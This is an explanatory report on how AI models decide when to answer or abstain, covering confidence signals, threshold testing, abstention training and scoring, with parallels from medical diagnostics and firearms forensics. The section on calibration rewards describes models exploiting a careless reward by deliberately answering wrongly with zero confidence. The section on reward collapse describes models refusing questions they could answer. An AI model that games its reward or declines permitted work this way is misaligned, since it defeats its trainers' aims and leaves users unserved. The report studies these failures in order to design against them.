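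**Token probabilities.** A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible token a probability. Developers can use these probabilities as a confidence signal, but providers of commercial models often don't reveal them. Their relationship to correctness can also change with the model's settings. In the smaller of Althoubi's two models, high probabilities for the answer's tokens were a sign of a correct answer when reasoning was off, but of a wrong one when it was on. A developer who set a threshold with reasoning off and then turned it on would be withholding the better answers.

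In a variant of this method, the developer shows the model its proposed answer, asks whether it is true, and compares the probabilities of "True" and "False". Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, using Qwen3-14B on 2,000 trivia questions and averaging the results for thresholds of 65% and 85%. With the raw probabilities, the system answered 71% of the questions and got 36% of those answers wrong. After recalibration on 500 other questions, it answered 20% and got 23% of those wrong, and at the 85% threshold it gave only two answers. Recalibration removed the overconfidence but couldn't make the signal better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

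**Internal probes.** A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity to predict whether its answer is correct. It may pick up information that the model doesn't put into words. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites Miao and Ungar (2026), who found that the signals for calibration and for stated confidence lie in perpendicular directions in that activity. To train a probe, a developer needs access to the activity and enough graded answers. The probe may also learn quirks of its training questions. Althoubi saw this kind of problem with a learned combination of six confidence signals, which brought no improvement outside the set of mathematics problems used to fit it.

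**A second model as judge.** Terven and colleagues also trained a separate copy of Qwen3-14B to predict whether the original's answers were right. Using those predictions, the system answered 31% of the same trivia questions and got 14.5% of those wrong. It answered more questions, with a lower error rate, than it did with the recalibrated signal.

Adding judges helps less than one might expect, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models from seven families were equivalent to about two independent judges. *RoPoLL* (2026) measured average correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 among 13 judges, depending on the data. By the formula above, even an unlimited panel with those correlations would be equivalent to only 1.4 to 2 independent judges.

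None of these signals is clearly best in general. In a comparison on 50 of the science questions, Ding found that agreement, stated confidence and the true-or-false method were all weakly related to correctness, and the differences between them were well within the margin of error. Developers will have to compare them on their own questions.

### Testing a threshold on graded questions

To choose and test a threshold, a developer needs graded questions that resemble the ones users ask and were not used to build the assistant. The developer uses some of them to recalibrate the confidence signal and choose the threshold, then keeps both unchanged and runs the assistant once on the rest.

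Suppose the developer wants at most 5% of answers to be wrong, and the assistant makes 2 errors in 100 answers. An assistant that is wrong 6% of the time would make 2 or fewer errors in about one such test in 18. The Clopper-Pearson method gives a one-sided 95% upper limit of about 6.2%, so the developer can't yet conclude that the assistant meets the target. (A one-sided limit is appropriate because the developer only needs to rule out an error rate that is too high.) With 6 errors in 300 answers, the observed rate is still 2%, but the upper limit is about 3.9%, which is below the target.

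Even an assistant that makes no errors needs 59 answers to show that its error rate is below 5%, and one that makes two errors needs 124. Declined questions don't count towards these totals, so an assistant that answers 40% of questions must be asked 750 questions to produce 300 answers.

The grading also needs checking. Terven and colleagues graded with a program that matched each answer to a list of accepted ones. When they reviewed 150 responses, they found 40 correct ones that the program had marked wrong. They had sampled separately from responses marked right and those marked wrong, among other groups, so these counts don't show how common grading errors were in the whole test. But even a few such errors per 100 answers would matter when the target is 5%.

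A low error rate among answers doesn't prove the threshold is in the right place. Suppose 90 answers each have a 99% chance of being right and 10 each have a 60% chance. On average, 4.9 of the 100 will be wrong, which meets the 5% target. But if L is 3 and declining carries no penalty, the assistant should have withheld the last ten, since each had less than a 75% chance of being right. The overall error rate doesn't reveal this because the easy questions keep it low. A developer can find such answers by separately grading a batch of answers whose confidence was just above the threshold.

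Choosing the threshold and testing it on the same questions makes the result look better than it is. A single test at the 95% level has up to a 5% chance of passing an assistant whose true error rate is exactly 5%. If a developer tries 20 unrelated versions of such an assistant and keeps the best, there is up to a 64% chance that at least one passes. Neighbouring thresholds share most of their answers, so comparing 20 of them still inflates the result, but by less. Terven and colleagues therefore say that any method chosen after seeing their results will need a new test set.

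### Conformal methods

Conformal methods choose the threshold automatically and allow for the sample size. In one version, the developer takes n graded questions and sets a limit on the chance that the assistant will answer the next question wrongly. The developer starts with the strictest threshold and lowers it as long as (wrong answers + 1)/(n + 1) stays within the limit. With 999 questions and a limit of 5%, the assistant can give up to 49 wrong answers. The 1 added in the numerator allows for the possibility that the next answer will be wrong.

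This works even if the confidence signal is poor, although a poor signal leads to a stricter threshold and fewer answers. But the limit applies to wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the assistant declines. If the assistant answers 400 of the 999 questions and gets 49 wrong, it is within the 5% limit even though 12% of its answers are wrong. The guarantee also holds only on average over the samples of graded questions the developer might have drawn, so an unlucky sample can produce a threshold that is too low.

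A developer who cares about the error rate among answers can use a related procedure. Before looking at the results, the developer lists thresholds from strictest to most lenient, starting with one strict enough to be safe but lenient enough to produce at least 59 answers. The developer then calculates the upper limit for each threshold in that order, stops at the first threshold that fails, and uses the last one that passed. Because the order is fixed and the search ends at the first failure, the chance of choosing a threshold that misses the target is still at most 5%.

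All these guarantees assume that future questions are exchangeable with the graded ones, meaning that a future question could just as well have appeared in the graded set. Users can break this assumption by asking about something new.

The trivia system did badly when the questions changed. Terven and colleagues applied their trained judge to a second set of factual questions, NQ-Open, without recalibrating it. At a threshold of 65%, no more than 35% of the answers should have been wrong. The error rate was 16% on the original type of question but 46% on the new set. Averaged over both thresholds, the system scored lower on the new set than if it had declined every question.

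Laboratory cut-offs can shift in the same way. *Diagnostic performance of an automated plasma p-tau217 chemiluminescent assay* applied the 95% rule to two groups of patients in China. The cut-offs were 1.54 and 3.94 in the first group but 2.77 and 4.66 in the second. A level of 4.2 would be positive by the first pair and inconclusive by the second. A hospital that adopts an assistant the developer tested on the general public should therefore repeat the test on its own staff's questions.

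### Who should choose the error penalty

Kalai and colleagues point out that users rarely say how bad a wrong answer would be. Someone else therefore usually has to choose L. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. That ranking implies only that L is greater than d, which allows almost any threshold.

The developer knows the most about how reliable the model's confidence is but the least about how the answer will be used. A novelist or a nurse could ask the same question about a drug's side effects, so a single value of L would be too low for the nurse or too high for the novelist.

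An organisation that deploys the assistant knows more about its users. A hospital can set a high L for questions about doses and a low one for directions to the car park. But an organisation's interests may differ from its users' interests. If it worries about lawsuits, it may set L too high, because people are more likely to sue over a wrong answer than a missing one. A shop that wants its assistant to close sales may set L too low.

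Regulators can correct for this where the use is narrow enough. In May 2025 the FDA, the US medicines regulator, cleared the first blood test to help diagnose Alzheimer's disease. In a study of 499 patients, further tests confirmed 91.7% of its positive results and 97.3% of its negative ones, and fewer than 20% of patients had an indeterminate result, according to Epocrates' *FDA greenlights first blood test to aid Alzheimer’s diagnosis* (2025). A regulator could use the same kind of figures to judge an assistant that calculates drug doses, but it couldn't realistically set L for every question people ask a general assistant.

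Users know their own circumstances best. Few could name a value for L, but many could say "a rough idea is fine" or "I'm about to sign the contract", and an assistant can adjust its threshold to match. However, users may not know what is at stake. For example, the man who replaced his table salt with bromide did not know that the answer could put him in hospital.

It is probably most sensible to divide the choice of threshold. The developer would set a default for each broad type of question, and the deploying organisation would adjust it for its own users. Individual users could ask for more or less caution, but they couldn't lower the threshold where a mistake would mainly hurt someone else, such as a patient or a child. A regulator could set a minimum threshold for the few uses where errors are both serious and easy to define.

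When the stakes are high, a rough value of L is enough to set the threshold approximately. Doubling L from 9 to 18 raises the threshold only from 90% to about 95%. But the answer rate can change much more. With the recalibrated true-or-false signal, Terven and colleagues' system answered 40% of the trivia questions at a threshold of 65% and 0.1% at 85%. Whoever chooses L should first check, at several values, how many questions the assistant would answer and how many of those answers would be wrong.

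## Training and building an assistant that declines at the threshold

To make an assistant keep to a chosen threshold, a developer can train the model to decline or use a separate program to withhold the model's weaker answers. Either method has to counteract the first stage of training, which leads the model to produce plausible false statements even when the training text contains no errors.

### Why models invent facts

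In that first stage, a language model learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of text. It gets good at anything with a pattern, such as spelling, but birthdays have no pattern. If one obituary gives a woman's birthday as 4 March and no other text mentions it, nothing about her makes 4 March more plausible than 5 March. A model that has learned the format of birthdays but hasn't retained this one will complete a sentence about her birthday with a well-formed date that is probably wrong.

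Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing writing statements with judging them. They use a language model to judge a statement by counting it as true if the model gives it a high enough probability. They prove that, when half the judged statements are false, the model's error rate in writing statements is at least roughly twice its error rate in judging them. A model that can't tell false birthdays from true ones therefore can't avoid writing false ones. The proof assumes that the model is roughly calibrated, which training on prediction tends to ensure.

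For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, a model's rate of invention is at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, we would expect the model to invent at least about 20% of birthdays. Facts seen once matter because they indicate how many the model has never seen. Alan Turing used the same reasoning to estimate the chance that the next item in a sample will be new. Capital cities appear many times, so models rarely get them wrong. The bound doesn't explain why models often make up references, since other texts usually mention a published paper several times. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this happens because neural networks store titles less well than databases do.

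Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't remove the problem, but the bound applies only to the model after this first stage. OpenAI argues that a model need not invent facts, because it can decline when it is uncertain. Later training has to teach it to decline.

### Teaching with examples of "I don't know"

In R-Tuning, the developer asks the model questions with known answers, replaces each wrong answer with "I don't know", and trains the model on the result. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, tried a version of this on Granite-3.3-2B, a small open model from IBM. The model had been getting about half the questions wrong, so many of the training examples had "I don't know" as the answer, and after training it gave that reply about 60% of the time. Further training with rewards didn't correct the problem.

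After training, the model declined 44% of competition maths problems, got 21% right and got 34% wrong. It declined more often than before, but the share of its answers that were wrong rose from 54% to 61%.

Jha and colleagues also tried replacing 30% of the answers at random, which can teach a model how often to decline but not when. On medical exam questions, Granite then declined 21% of the time, and its error rate among answers was 51%, against 52% before. (The test sets had only around 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.)

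A larger comparison also favours using a confidence filter over retraining the model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, applied R-Tuning to three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on three sets of factual questions. On average, 29% of the trained models' answers were wrong, compared with 24% for the original models when a confidence filter limited them to answering the same share of questions.

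A developer can check whether training has made a model decline too broadly by repeating questions that it answered correctly before training. If it now declines many of them, it has learned to repeat a stock refusal more than to judge when to decline. The training examples also go out of date, because a model that later learns new facts may still decline the questions it once got wrong.

### Rewarding abstention

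In reinforcement learning, the model answers each question several times, a program scores the replies, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. Jha and colleagues gave 1 point for a correct answer, subtracted 1 for a wrong one, and varied the reward for "I don't know". For a reward of r, the formula in the previous section gives a threshold of (1 + r)/2. The table shows the results on four-option medical questions for Granite and the somewhat larger Qwen-3-4B.

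| Reward for "I don't know" | Implied threshold | Granite: right / wrong / declined | Qwen: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

At the lowest reward for declining, neither model ever declined, which is reasonable because a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time. At the highest reward, Granite declined every question. Before training, Granite got slightly more questions wrong than right, so answering everything earned an average of −0.06 points, while declining everything earned 0.3. Qwen earned 0.35 by answering everything, so it would never have gained by declining everything.

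Granite should still have answered the questions it knew. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model may stop answering them. Suppose a wrong answer loses L points, declining scores zero, and the training questions are so hard that answering them all loses points on average. Training then makes the model less likely to answer. If the model relies on much the same internal signal for every question, it also becomes less likely to answer the easy ones.

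Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, but once a model has almost stopped answering, neither this penalty nor the reward can bring it back quickly. If the model answers with probability a, the effects of the reward and the penalty are both multiplied by a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when a is one half and about 0.001 when a is 0.001.

Che and colleagues produced this collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B, another small model. On 500 trivia questions that it could answer, its median probability of answering fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. When the researchers forced it to answer, it still got 94% to 97% right. In a control run, they removed the reward signal only from the hard questions, and the model kept answering the easy ones. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter version also collapsed within ten steps and recovered only after more than 6,000.

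The average reward rises towards zero during the collapse, so a developer who watches only that figure will see an improvement. A developer who also tracked how often the model answers questions it is known to get right would spot the problem at once.

A common way of computing the training signal can also cancel the effect of the penalty the developer chose. It compares each reply's score with the scores of other replies to the same question, then divides the difference by the spread of those scores. If 63 of 64 replies decline and one is wrong, the wrong one gets the same negative signal whether the penalty L is 1 or 9, because the spread grows with the penalty. In this situation, the model learns a threshold of 50%, even if L is 4.5 and the threshold should have been 82%.

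The researchers chose a mix of questions on which answering everything lost points, and they required the model's first word to show whether it was answering or declining. Other developers have had better results with a penalty of 1 and probably easier questions. Developers would benefit from calculating beforehand what the model would score by answering everything. With a penalty of L = 9, it would need to get more than 90% of the training questions right to avoid a loss, which would leave few mistakes to learn from.

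A reward for declining can also have no effect if the model never declines during training. Granite originally declined 0.03% of the maths problems, and after reward training alone it declined none. When Jha and colleagues trained it on the random "I don't know" examples before the reward training, it declined 39%, and the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 54% to 43%.

### When the stakes change and the answer rate doesn't

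Zhang and colleagues retrained three models with TruthRL, a reinforcement-learning method, using rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 for declining. Changing the reward moved the answer rate by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine combinations of model and question set. Qwen2.5-7B answered about 73% of one set of trivia questions at all three rewards. The same kind of change had taken Granite from never declining to always declining, so the reward does not dependably control how often a model declines.

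Putting the threshold in the prompt may not help either. In October 2026, Terven and colleagues compared the separate judge described in the previous section with policies, which are models trained to decide for themselves whether to answer. They trained Qwen3-14B with stated thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90%, then tested it at 65% and 85%. The higher threshold lowered the policy's answer rate by only 2 percentage points, about the same as in a version whose rewards had ignored the stated threshold. The judge's answer rate fell from about 41% to 21%.

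The best of the four policies answered 28% of the trivia questions and got 22% of those wrong. The judge released slightly more answers, and only 14.5% of them were wrong. Neither approach carried over well to the second set of factual questions. The policy that did best on trivia got 48.5% of its answers wrong, and all four policies would have scored higher by declining everything. The judge also failed on this set, as the previous section described.

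The policies trained on fewer questions than the judge (504 compared with 2,000), and their results varied a good deal between training runs, so the study doesn't rule out reinforcement learning. But the judge is the better method to try first, because each judge took less than 40 minutes to train and each policy took about two hours.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

During training, a developer can have the model answer every question and state its confidence, with a higher reward when that confidence is accurate, instead of rewarding the decision to decline. The threshold then applies only when the assistant is in use.

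A careless version of this reward can reward wrong answers. Suppose the model's only penalty is the Brier score, the squared gap between its stated confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). A model that has a 40% chance of being right and states 40% confidence loses 0.24 points on average. A model that deliberately gives a wrong answer and states 0% confidence loses nothing.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out which rewards avoid this. Adding 1 point for a correct answer is enough in this example, because the honest model then averages 0.4 − 0.24 = 0.16 and the deliberate mistake still scores 0. If the confidence penalty were three times as large, the honest model would average −0.32 and the deliberate mistake would again score higher. Tan and colleagues observed models exploiting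 such rewards in experiments.

They also prove that using a safe reward of this type is equivalent to scoring the model at many thresholds at once, each with its own error penalty. Squared error plus a point for correctness covers every threshold from 0 to 100%, with more weight on the low ones. A developer can therefore change the threshold later without retraining. Other safe rewards penalize overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence, which may suit an assistant whose mistakes have serious consequences.

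Che and colleagues recommend this approach to remedy the collapse they found. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same mix of questions, with a reward of 2 for correctness. The share of answers that passed the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. However, they read the confidence from the model's internal activity, so they didn't test whether the model could state its confidence accurately.

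A badly designed reward improves calibration but lowers accuracy, so a developer has to track both. Low confidence on questions the model used to answer correctly is a warning sign.

### Deciding outside the model

Zhang and colleagues propose training the model only to answer correctly, not to abstain. The developer then fits a probe to the model's internal activity and withholds any answer that the probe scores below a cut-off. Moving the cut-off changes the answer rate immediately.

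The researchers compared this with three ways of training models to abstain, always at the same answer rate. On average, its error rate among answers was 8.1 percentage points lower than R-Tuning's and 9.4 points lower than that of UCPO, a recent reinforcement-learning method. It beat TruthRL by only 1.5 points and in only 17 of 27 comparisons. Nearly all of the advantage over TruthRL came from Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model.

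TruthRL made fewer errors than the original models mainly because its training taught it more correct answers. Abstention contributed little to this advantage. About 84% of the answers TruthRL withheld were ones the original model would have got wrong, but a filter that sampled several answers from the original model and measured how much their meaning varied was equally good at choosing which answers to withhold.

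Training for accuracy can weaken a model's confidence signals. In Llama-3.1-8B, it markedly weakened the signals that need no graded answers. The probe remained reliable because it was refitted after training. A developer who updates the model but keeps the old filter may therefore release more wrong answers, even though the new model is more accurate.

### How a model settles between answering and declining

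Filters of this kind can work because a model's internal signals often indicate that a question is unanswerable even though the model answers it. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (September 2026), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues examined ten open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters just before each wrote its first word. They took the model's score for its likeliest first word of an answer and subtracted its score for the likeliest first word of a reply such as "I don't know". The difference correctly predicted whether the model would answer or decline in 97.6% of cases. It was usually lower for unanswerable questions, but for 27% of them it still favoured answering.

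The researchers then found that about 5% of each model's components affected this difference. The components that favoured answering tended to act in earlier layers than those that favoured declining, which were often too weak to reverse the decision. Amplifying the components that favoured answering almost eliminated unnecessary abstentions, but amplifying those that favoured declining, even a thousandfold, didn't eliminate unsupported answers.

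A small classifier trained on the activity of these components chose correctly between answering and declining 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the models. It declined 13% of answerable questions, while the models declined 32%. On two new sets of questions, the gain in accuracy shrank to about 7 points. The study covers questions that nobody could answer from the information given, so a classifier like this might not detect when a model gets an obscure birthday wrong.

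A developer can test whether an assistant's answer came from the documents it was given or from memory, without access to the model's internal activity. In *Twin Worlds*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) replace the names in the question and documents with invented ones and ask again. If the documents say who runs a company, the answer should change to the matching invented name. If the model was relying on memory, it probably won't. Their system makes three such versions and declines unless the answers to at least two correspond to the original answer.

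With GPT-5.1, this name-swapping method raised the abstention rate from 5% to 70% on a test where the documents never justified an answer. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several documents, it declined only 0.3% of questions. Another method, which judged whether the documents were sufficient, declined 71% on the first test but also 14% on HotpotQA. The name-swapping method requires running the model four times per question and suits only questions about named people, places, organisations or dates.

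### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) gave several of these models school maths problems with a necessary number removed, along with other unanswerable questions. The reasoning models were worse at declining these than at answering complete questions, while ordinary versions of the same models showed the opposite pattern overall. The reasoning models also wrote at least as much about unanswerable questions as about answerable ones. They typically identified the missing information within the first quarter of their working but carried on, sometimes by making up a likely number.

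The researchers trained four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, rewarding the right decision and penalizing the share of reasoning that came after the model identified the gap. Abstention on unanswerable questions rose by about 15 points or more, while accuracy on answerable ones fell by 3 points. Average reasoning length on unanswerable questions fell from 1,261 to 591 tokens. A plain length penalty cut it to 243 tokens, but accuracy fell by 9 points.

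Abstention also improved when the researchers rewarded only the right decision, even though this hardly shortened the models' reasoning. Rewarding efficiency mainly reduces computation. This suggests that long reasoning is not the main reason these models fail to decline. Training that rewards them only for reaching an answer seems a likelier cause.

A developer can also use a separate program to stop a model's reasoning. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, compiled 102 expressions of doubt, such as "without the details". Their program counts these every 250 tokens and stops the model if they become unusually frequent. The developer sets the limit using only solvable problems, and chooses the share of them, such as 5%, on which the program may stop the model by mistake.

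Across 12 models and four sets of maths problems, the more sensitive version of the program stopped work on 49% to 75% of flawed problems and 3% to 6% of sound ones. Telling the models to answer only if confident had little effect on three of the four sets. The program did worst where models gave short answers, because many of these answers ended before the first check. It also can't help when a model never expresses its doubts.

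A probe of the model's internal activity caught more flawed problems than the phrase counter did, but it was less reliable on new material. With Qwen3-14B, the probe stopped 6% of sound problems similar to those used to set its limit, and 41% of those from a different maths test. The phrase counter stopped 4% and 6% respectively. A developer who tested the probe only on familiar problems would have missed this increase.

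### Commercial models

Most of these experiments used open models far smaller than the ones behind commercial assistants. The larger models respond at least a little to stated stakes. Kalai and colleagues found that announcing a penalty of 1 point raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. At higher penalties, as described earlier, both models still answered far too often.

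The skill can also get worse from one version to the next, as it did between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 in OpenAI's test with missing charts. OpenAI's figures don't show which training method caused this.

A developer who builds on a commercial model usually can't retrain it freely or read its internal activity. The developer can still state the penalty, swap names and use a second model as a judge, and can also count expressions of doubt if the provider shows the model's full working. The developer should repeat the tests whenever the provider changes the model, because the old cut-off may be wrong for the new version.

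## Scoring tests in which some questions go unanswered

Developers compare AI assistants by giving them the same questions and counting the right answers. This works well if every assistant answers every question. If one declines a third of them and another almost none, the developers have to decide how to score a declined question, and that decision can change which assistant scores higher. Researchers face the same choice with inconclusive results when they evaluate medical tests or forensic examiners.

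### One set of scans, five ways to score it

The study of CT scans for bladder cancer described earlier had these results for 747 patients:

| Scan result | Patients with cancer | Patients without cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 130 | 1 |
| Inconclusive | 10 | 101 |
| Negative | 8 | 497 |

Shinkins and colleagues use the study to show how much a test's measured accuracy depends on how researchers count inconclusive results, which made up 111 of the scans, or 15%. If researchers leave these scans out, the sensitivity is 130/138, or 94%, the specificity is 497/498, or 99.8%, and the positive predictive value is 99%. If they count them as positive, the sensitivity is 95%, but the specificity drops to 83% and the positive predictive value to 58%.

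How to count inconclusive scans depends on what happens to the patients. The original researchers were considering the scan as a replacement for flexible cystoscopy, in which a doctor looks into the bladder through a thin, bendable tube. Patients with an inconclusive scan would still need an examination with a rigid tube, just like those with a positive one, so for this purpose an inconclusive scan counts as positive. A hospital that relied on the more favorable figures would plan for 131 rigid-tube examinations but have to carry out 242.

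Researchers can score the same scans more strictly or more leniently. Under STARD, a guideline for reporting studies of diagnostic accuracy, they should state how they handled indeterminate results. EQUATOR Network's *Indeterminate results*, which explains this item, describes a best case, in which researchers count every such result as correct, and a worst case, in which they count every one as wrong. Researchers in a study of appendicitis used the worst case, so they counted an indeterminate result for a patient with appendicitis as a missed diagnosis.

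| Treatment of the inconclusive scans | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 94% | 99.8% | 99% |
| Count them as positive | 95% | 83% | 58% |
| Count them as negative | 88% | 99.8% | 99% |
| Best case: all correct | 95% | 99.8% | 99% |
| Worst case: all wrong | 88% | 83% | 56% |

Leaving the scans out gives almost the same figures here as counting them all as correct. It in effect means assuming that the scans nobody could classify would have been classified as accurately as the rest.

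Researchers can instead leave out the inconclusive results and add a figure that accounts for them. One option is the test yield (the answer rate), which was 85% for the bladder scans. Another is the share of all results that were correct, which was 84%, compared with 99% when inconclusive results are excluded. Shinkins and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because readers tend to look only at the familiar sensitivity and specificity, and researchers who pool studies usually analyse only those two.

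Shinkins and colleagues combined 22 reviews covering 1,156 studies of diagnostic accuracy and found that only 35% of the studies adequately reported whether they had any inconclusive results. The share ranged from zero to 66% between reviews, perhaps partly because reviewers interpreted the requirement differently. The missing information could matter a great deal, because up to 40% of results can be indeterminate for some tests, according to the EQUATOR Network.

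The usual scores for AI models correspond to rows of the table. Ordinary accuracy, the share of all questions a model answers correctly, is the worst case because it treats "I don't know" as a mistake. The error rate among answers leaves out declined questions. Although a best-case score would give full marks to an assistant that declined everything, researchers who study firearms examiners have often used a version of it.

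### An error rate of 0.4% or 37%

A gun leaves marks on the cartridge cases it ejects. A firearms examiner compares the marks on two cases and reports an identification (the same gun fired both), an elimination (different guns fired them) or an inconclusive result. In *Firearm forensics black-box studies for examiners and algorithms using measured 3D surface topographies*, Chapnick and colleagues (2020) tested 76 examiners on scans of cartridge cases whose origin the researchers knew.

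| Truth | Identification | Inconclusive | Elimination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 453 | 38 | 0 | 491 |
| Different guns | 3 | 254 | 436 | 693 |

A false identification could help to convict an innocent person, so the second row matters most to a defendant. If researchers count the 254 inconclusive results as correct, the examiners' error rate on samples from different guns is 3/693, or 0.4%. If they leave those results out, it is 3/439, or 0.7%. If they count them as errors, it is 257/693, or 37%.

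Most published studies of firearms examiners have counted inconclusive results as correct or ignored them. Under either rule, examiners can keep their error rates low by answering "inconclusive" whenever a comparison is hard. In *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024) give the extreme example of two imaginary methods, a useless one that always returns "inconclusive" and one that always gives the right answer. Both have an error rate of zero because neither ever makes a false identification or a false elimination.

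Swofford and colleagues at NIST, the US standards institute, also summarise the dispute about what to do instead. Dror and Scurich proposed in 2020 that some inconclusive results should count as errors. A panel of independent experts, or the majority of test takers, would decide which comparisons contained enough information for a definite answer, and an examiner who answered "inconclusive" on one of those would be wrong. Arkes and Koehler replied in 2021 that an examiner who answers "inconclusive" is judging the evidence insufficient and makes no claim about which gun fired the cartridge, so the answer can't be checked against the truth and is neither correct nor incorrect.

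The panel in Dror and Scurich's proposal measures agreement, so if most examiners share a bad habit, the panel will approve of it. But if nobody judges whether an inconclusive result was reasonable, an examiner who gives up too easily will never find out.

Dorfman and Valliant (2022), in *Inconclusives, errors, and error rates in forensic firearms analysis*, discuss published error rates, which are typically below 1%. Ideally, they would have instruments and statistical algorithms determine whether a comparison contained enough information. Until that is possible, they want researchers to test examiners without telling them they are being tested, and to treat every inconclusive result as a potential error.

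Hofmann, Carriquiry and Vanderplas (2020), in *Treatment of inconclusives in the AFTE range of conclusions*, recommend different rates for different purposes. A laboratory assessing its staff shouldn't count inconclusive results against them, because the marks may have been too poor for anyone to interpret. A court should count inconclusive results, because it needs to know how often the whole process fails to reach the right answer. On this view, 0.4% and 37% are both correct, but for different purposes.

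Hofmann and colleagues would also tell a court how often a particular conclusion is wrong. In Chapnick and colleagues' study, 3 of the 456 identifications (0.7%) were false. Swofford and colleagues object that this figure depends on the mix of comparisons, which the researchers chose. If the study had included ten times as many pairs from different guns and the examiners had performed equally well, 30 of 483 identifications (6%) would have been false. The positive predictive value of a medical test has the same weakness.

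Examiners in this study gave inconclusive results for 37% of the pairs from different guns but only 8% of the pairs from the same gun. The likelihood ratio is about 0.2, so an inconclusive result is evidence that the guns were different. Hofmann and colleagues found this pattern in several North American studies and suggested counting inconclusive results as eliminations when calculating error rates. In *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* (2023), Guyll, Madon and colleagues also found that inconclusive decisions predicted different guns, and they want prosecutors to disclose such results to the defence.

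Laboratory rules explain part of the pattern. Some laboratories, including the FBI's, don't let an examiner report an elimination based on fine marks alone unless the examiner has access to a gun of the same make and model. An examiner without one must report "inconclusive" even if the marks are plainly different. Similarly, if an assistant's developer has forbidden it to discuss drug doses, we can't infer from its failure to answer how much it knows about them.

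*A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies* (Luby and Kadane, 2025) looks at where inconclusive results come from. Suppose eight examiners each judge the same four pairs, and a quarter of their results are inconclusive. If two examiners reported "inconclusive" every time and the other six never did, those two examiners' habits explain the inconclusive results. If all eight reported "inconclusive" on one pair and no others, that pair was probably too hard.

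Real studies fall between these extremes, so Luby and Kadane compare how much the tendency toward inconclusive results varies between examiners and between pairs. They attribute inconclusive results to examiners in proportion to the examiners' share of the total variance. In a fingerprint study, that share was 20% for prints from different fingers. In a study of bullets from different guns, it was 87% for examiners who made at least some eliminations on the basis of fine marks. Luby and Kadane add the examiners' share of the inconclusive results to the errors and call the total a failure rate. It was 4% for the fingerprints, compared with a published error rate of 0.1%, and 51% for the bullets, compared with a published rate of 0.8%.

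In the reply *‘Inconclusives’: Divide and Conquer?*, Biedermann welcomes the attention to individual examiners but objects to treating any inconclusive result as a potential error. The examiner has abstained, and calling this a mistake assumes we know what the examiner should have said. Biedermann also doubts that users of these figures will understand the difference between a failure rate and an error rate. This worry seems reasonable, since anyone who sees "51%" next to "0.8%" is likely to read both as the share of wrong answers.

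Another option is to publish a range. *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons* (Cuellar, Vanderplas and colleagues, 2024) recommends an FDA procedure for medical tests: calculate the rates once with every inconclusive result counted as positive, and again with every one counted as negative. For one large study of cartridge cases, this gives a false identification rate between 0.9% and 51.4%. Such a wide range is awkward to present in court, but it accurately reflects how little the study settles.

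Swofford and colleagues propose publishing the whole table of two true states and three possible results. This is probably the best approach, because readers can calculate every rate in this dispute from the six counts but can't recover the counts from any pair of rates. The table doesn't show whether a particular abstention was justified. AI developers can investigate that more easily than forensic scientists can, because they can ask the same model the question again and tell it to guess.

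### How accuracy scores reward guessing

On most AI tests, a guess can gain a point but never lose one. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests of language models and found only one, WildBench, that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even WildBench may give more credit for a mistake than for expressing uncertainty. On its ten-point scale, a reply that doesn't help the user may earn 3 or 4 points, while a fair reply with factual errors earns 5 or 6. Many tests also use language models as graders, and these sometimes accept long answers that are wrong.

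A developer who picks the most accurate version of a model will therefore tend to pick one that guesses. Kalai and colleagues tested this in February 2026 with the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, which ask for facts such as the years in which the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. They ran the four models from the threshold test described earlier with and without the consistency check. In this check, a model answers twice, and the system replies "I don't know" if the model judges its two answers inconsistent.

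At first, the researchers did not tell the models how they would score the answers. The table shows what happened to each 100 questions. (The figures come from subtracting the published scores, so some may be off by a point.)

| Model | Alone: right / wrong / declined | With the consistency check: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 / 28 / 1 | 61 / 9 / 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 / 44 / 7 | 42 / 14 / 44 |
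| Grok 4 | 49 / 47 / 4 | 36 / 15 / 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 / 30 / 33 | 34 / 20 / 46 |

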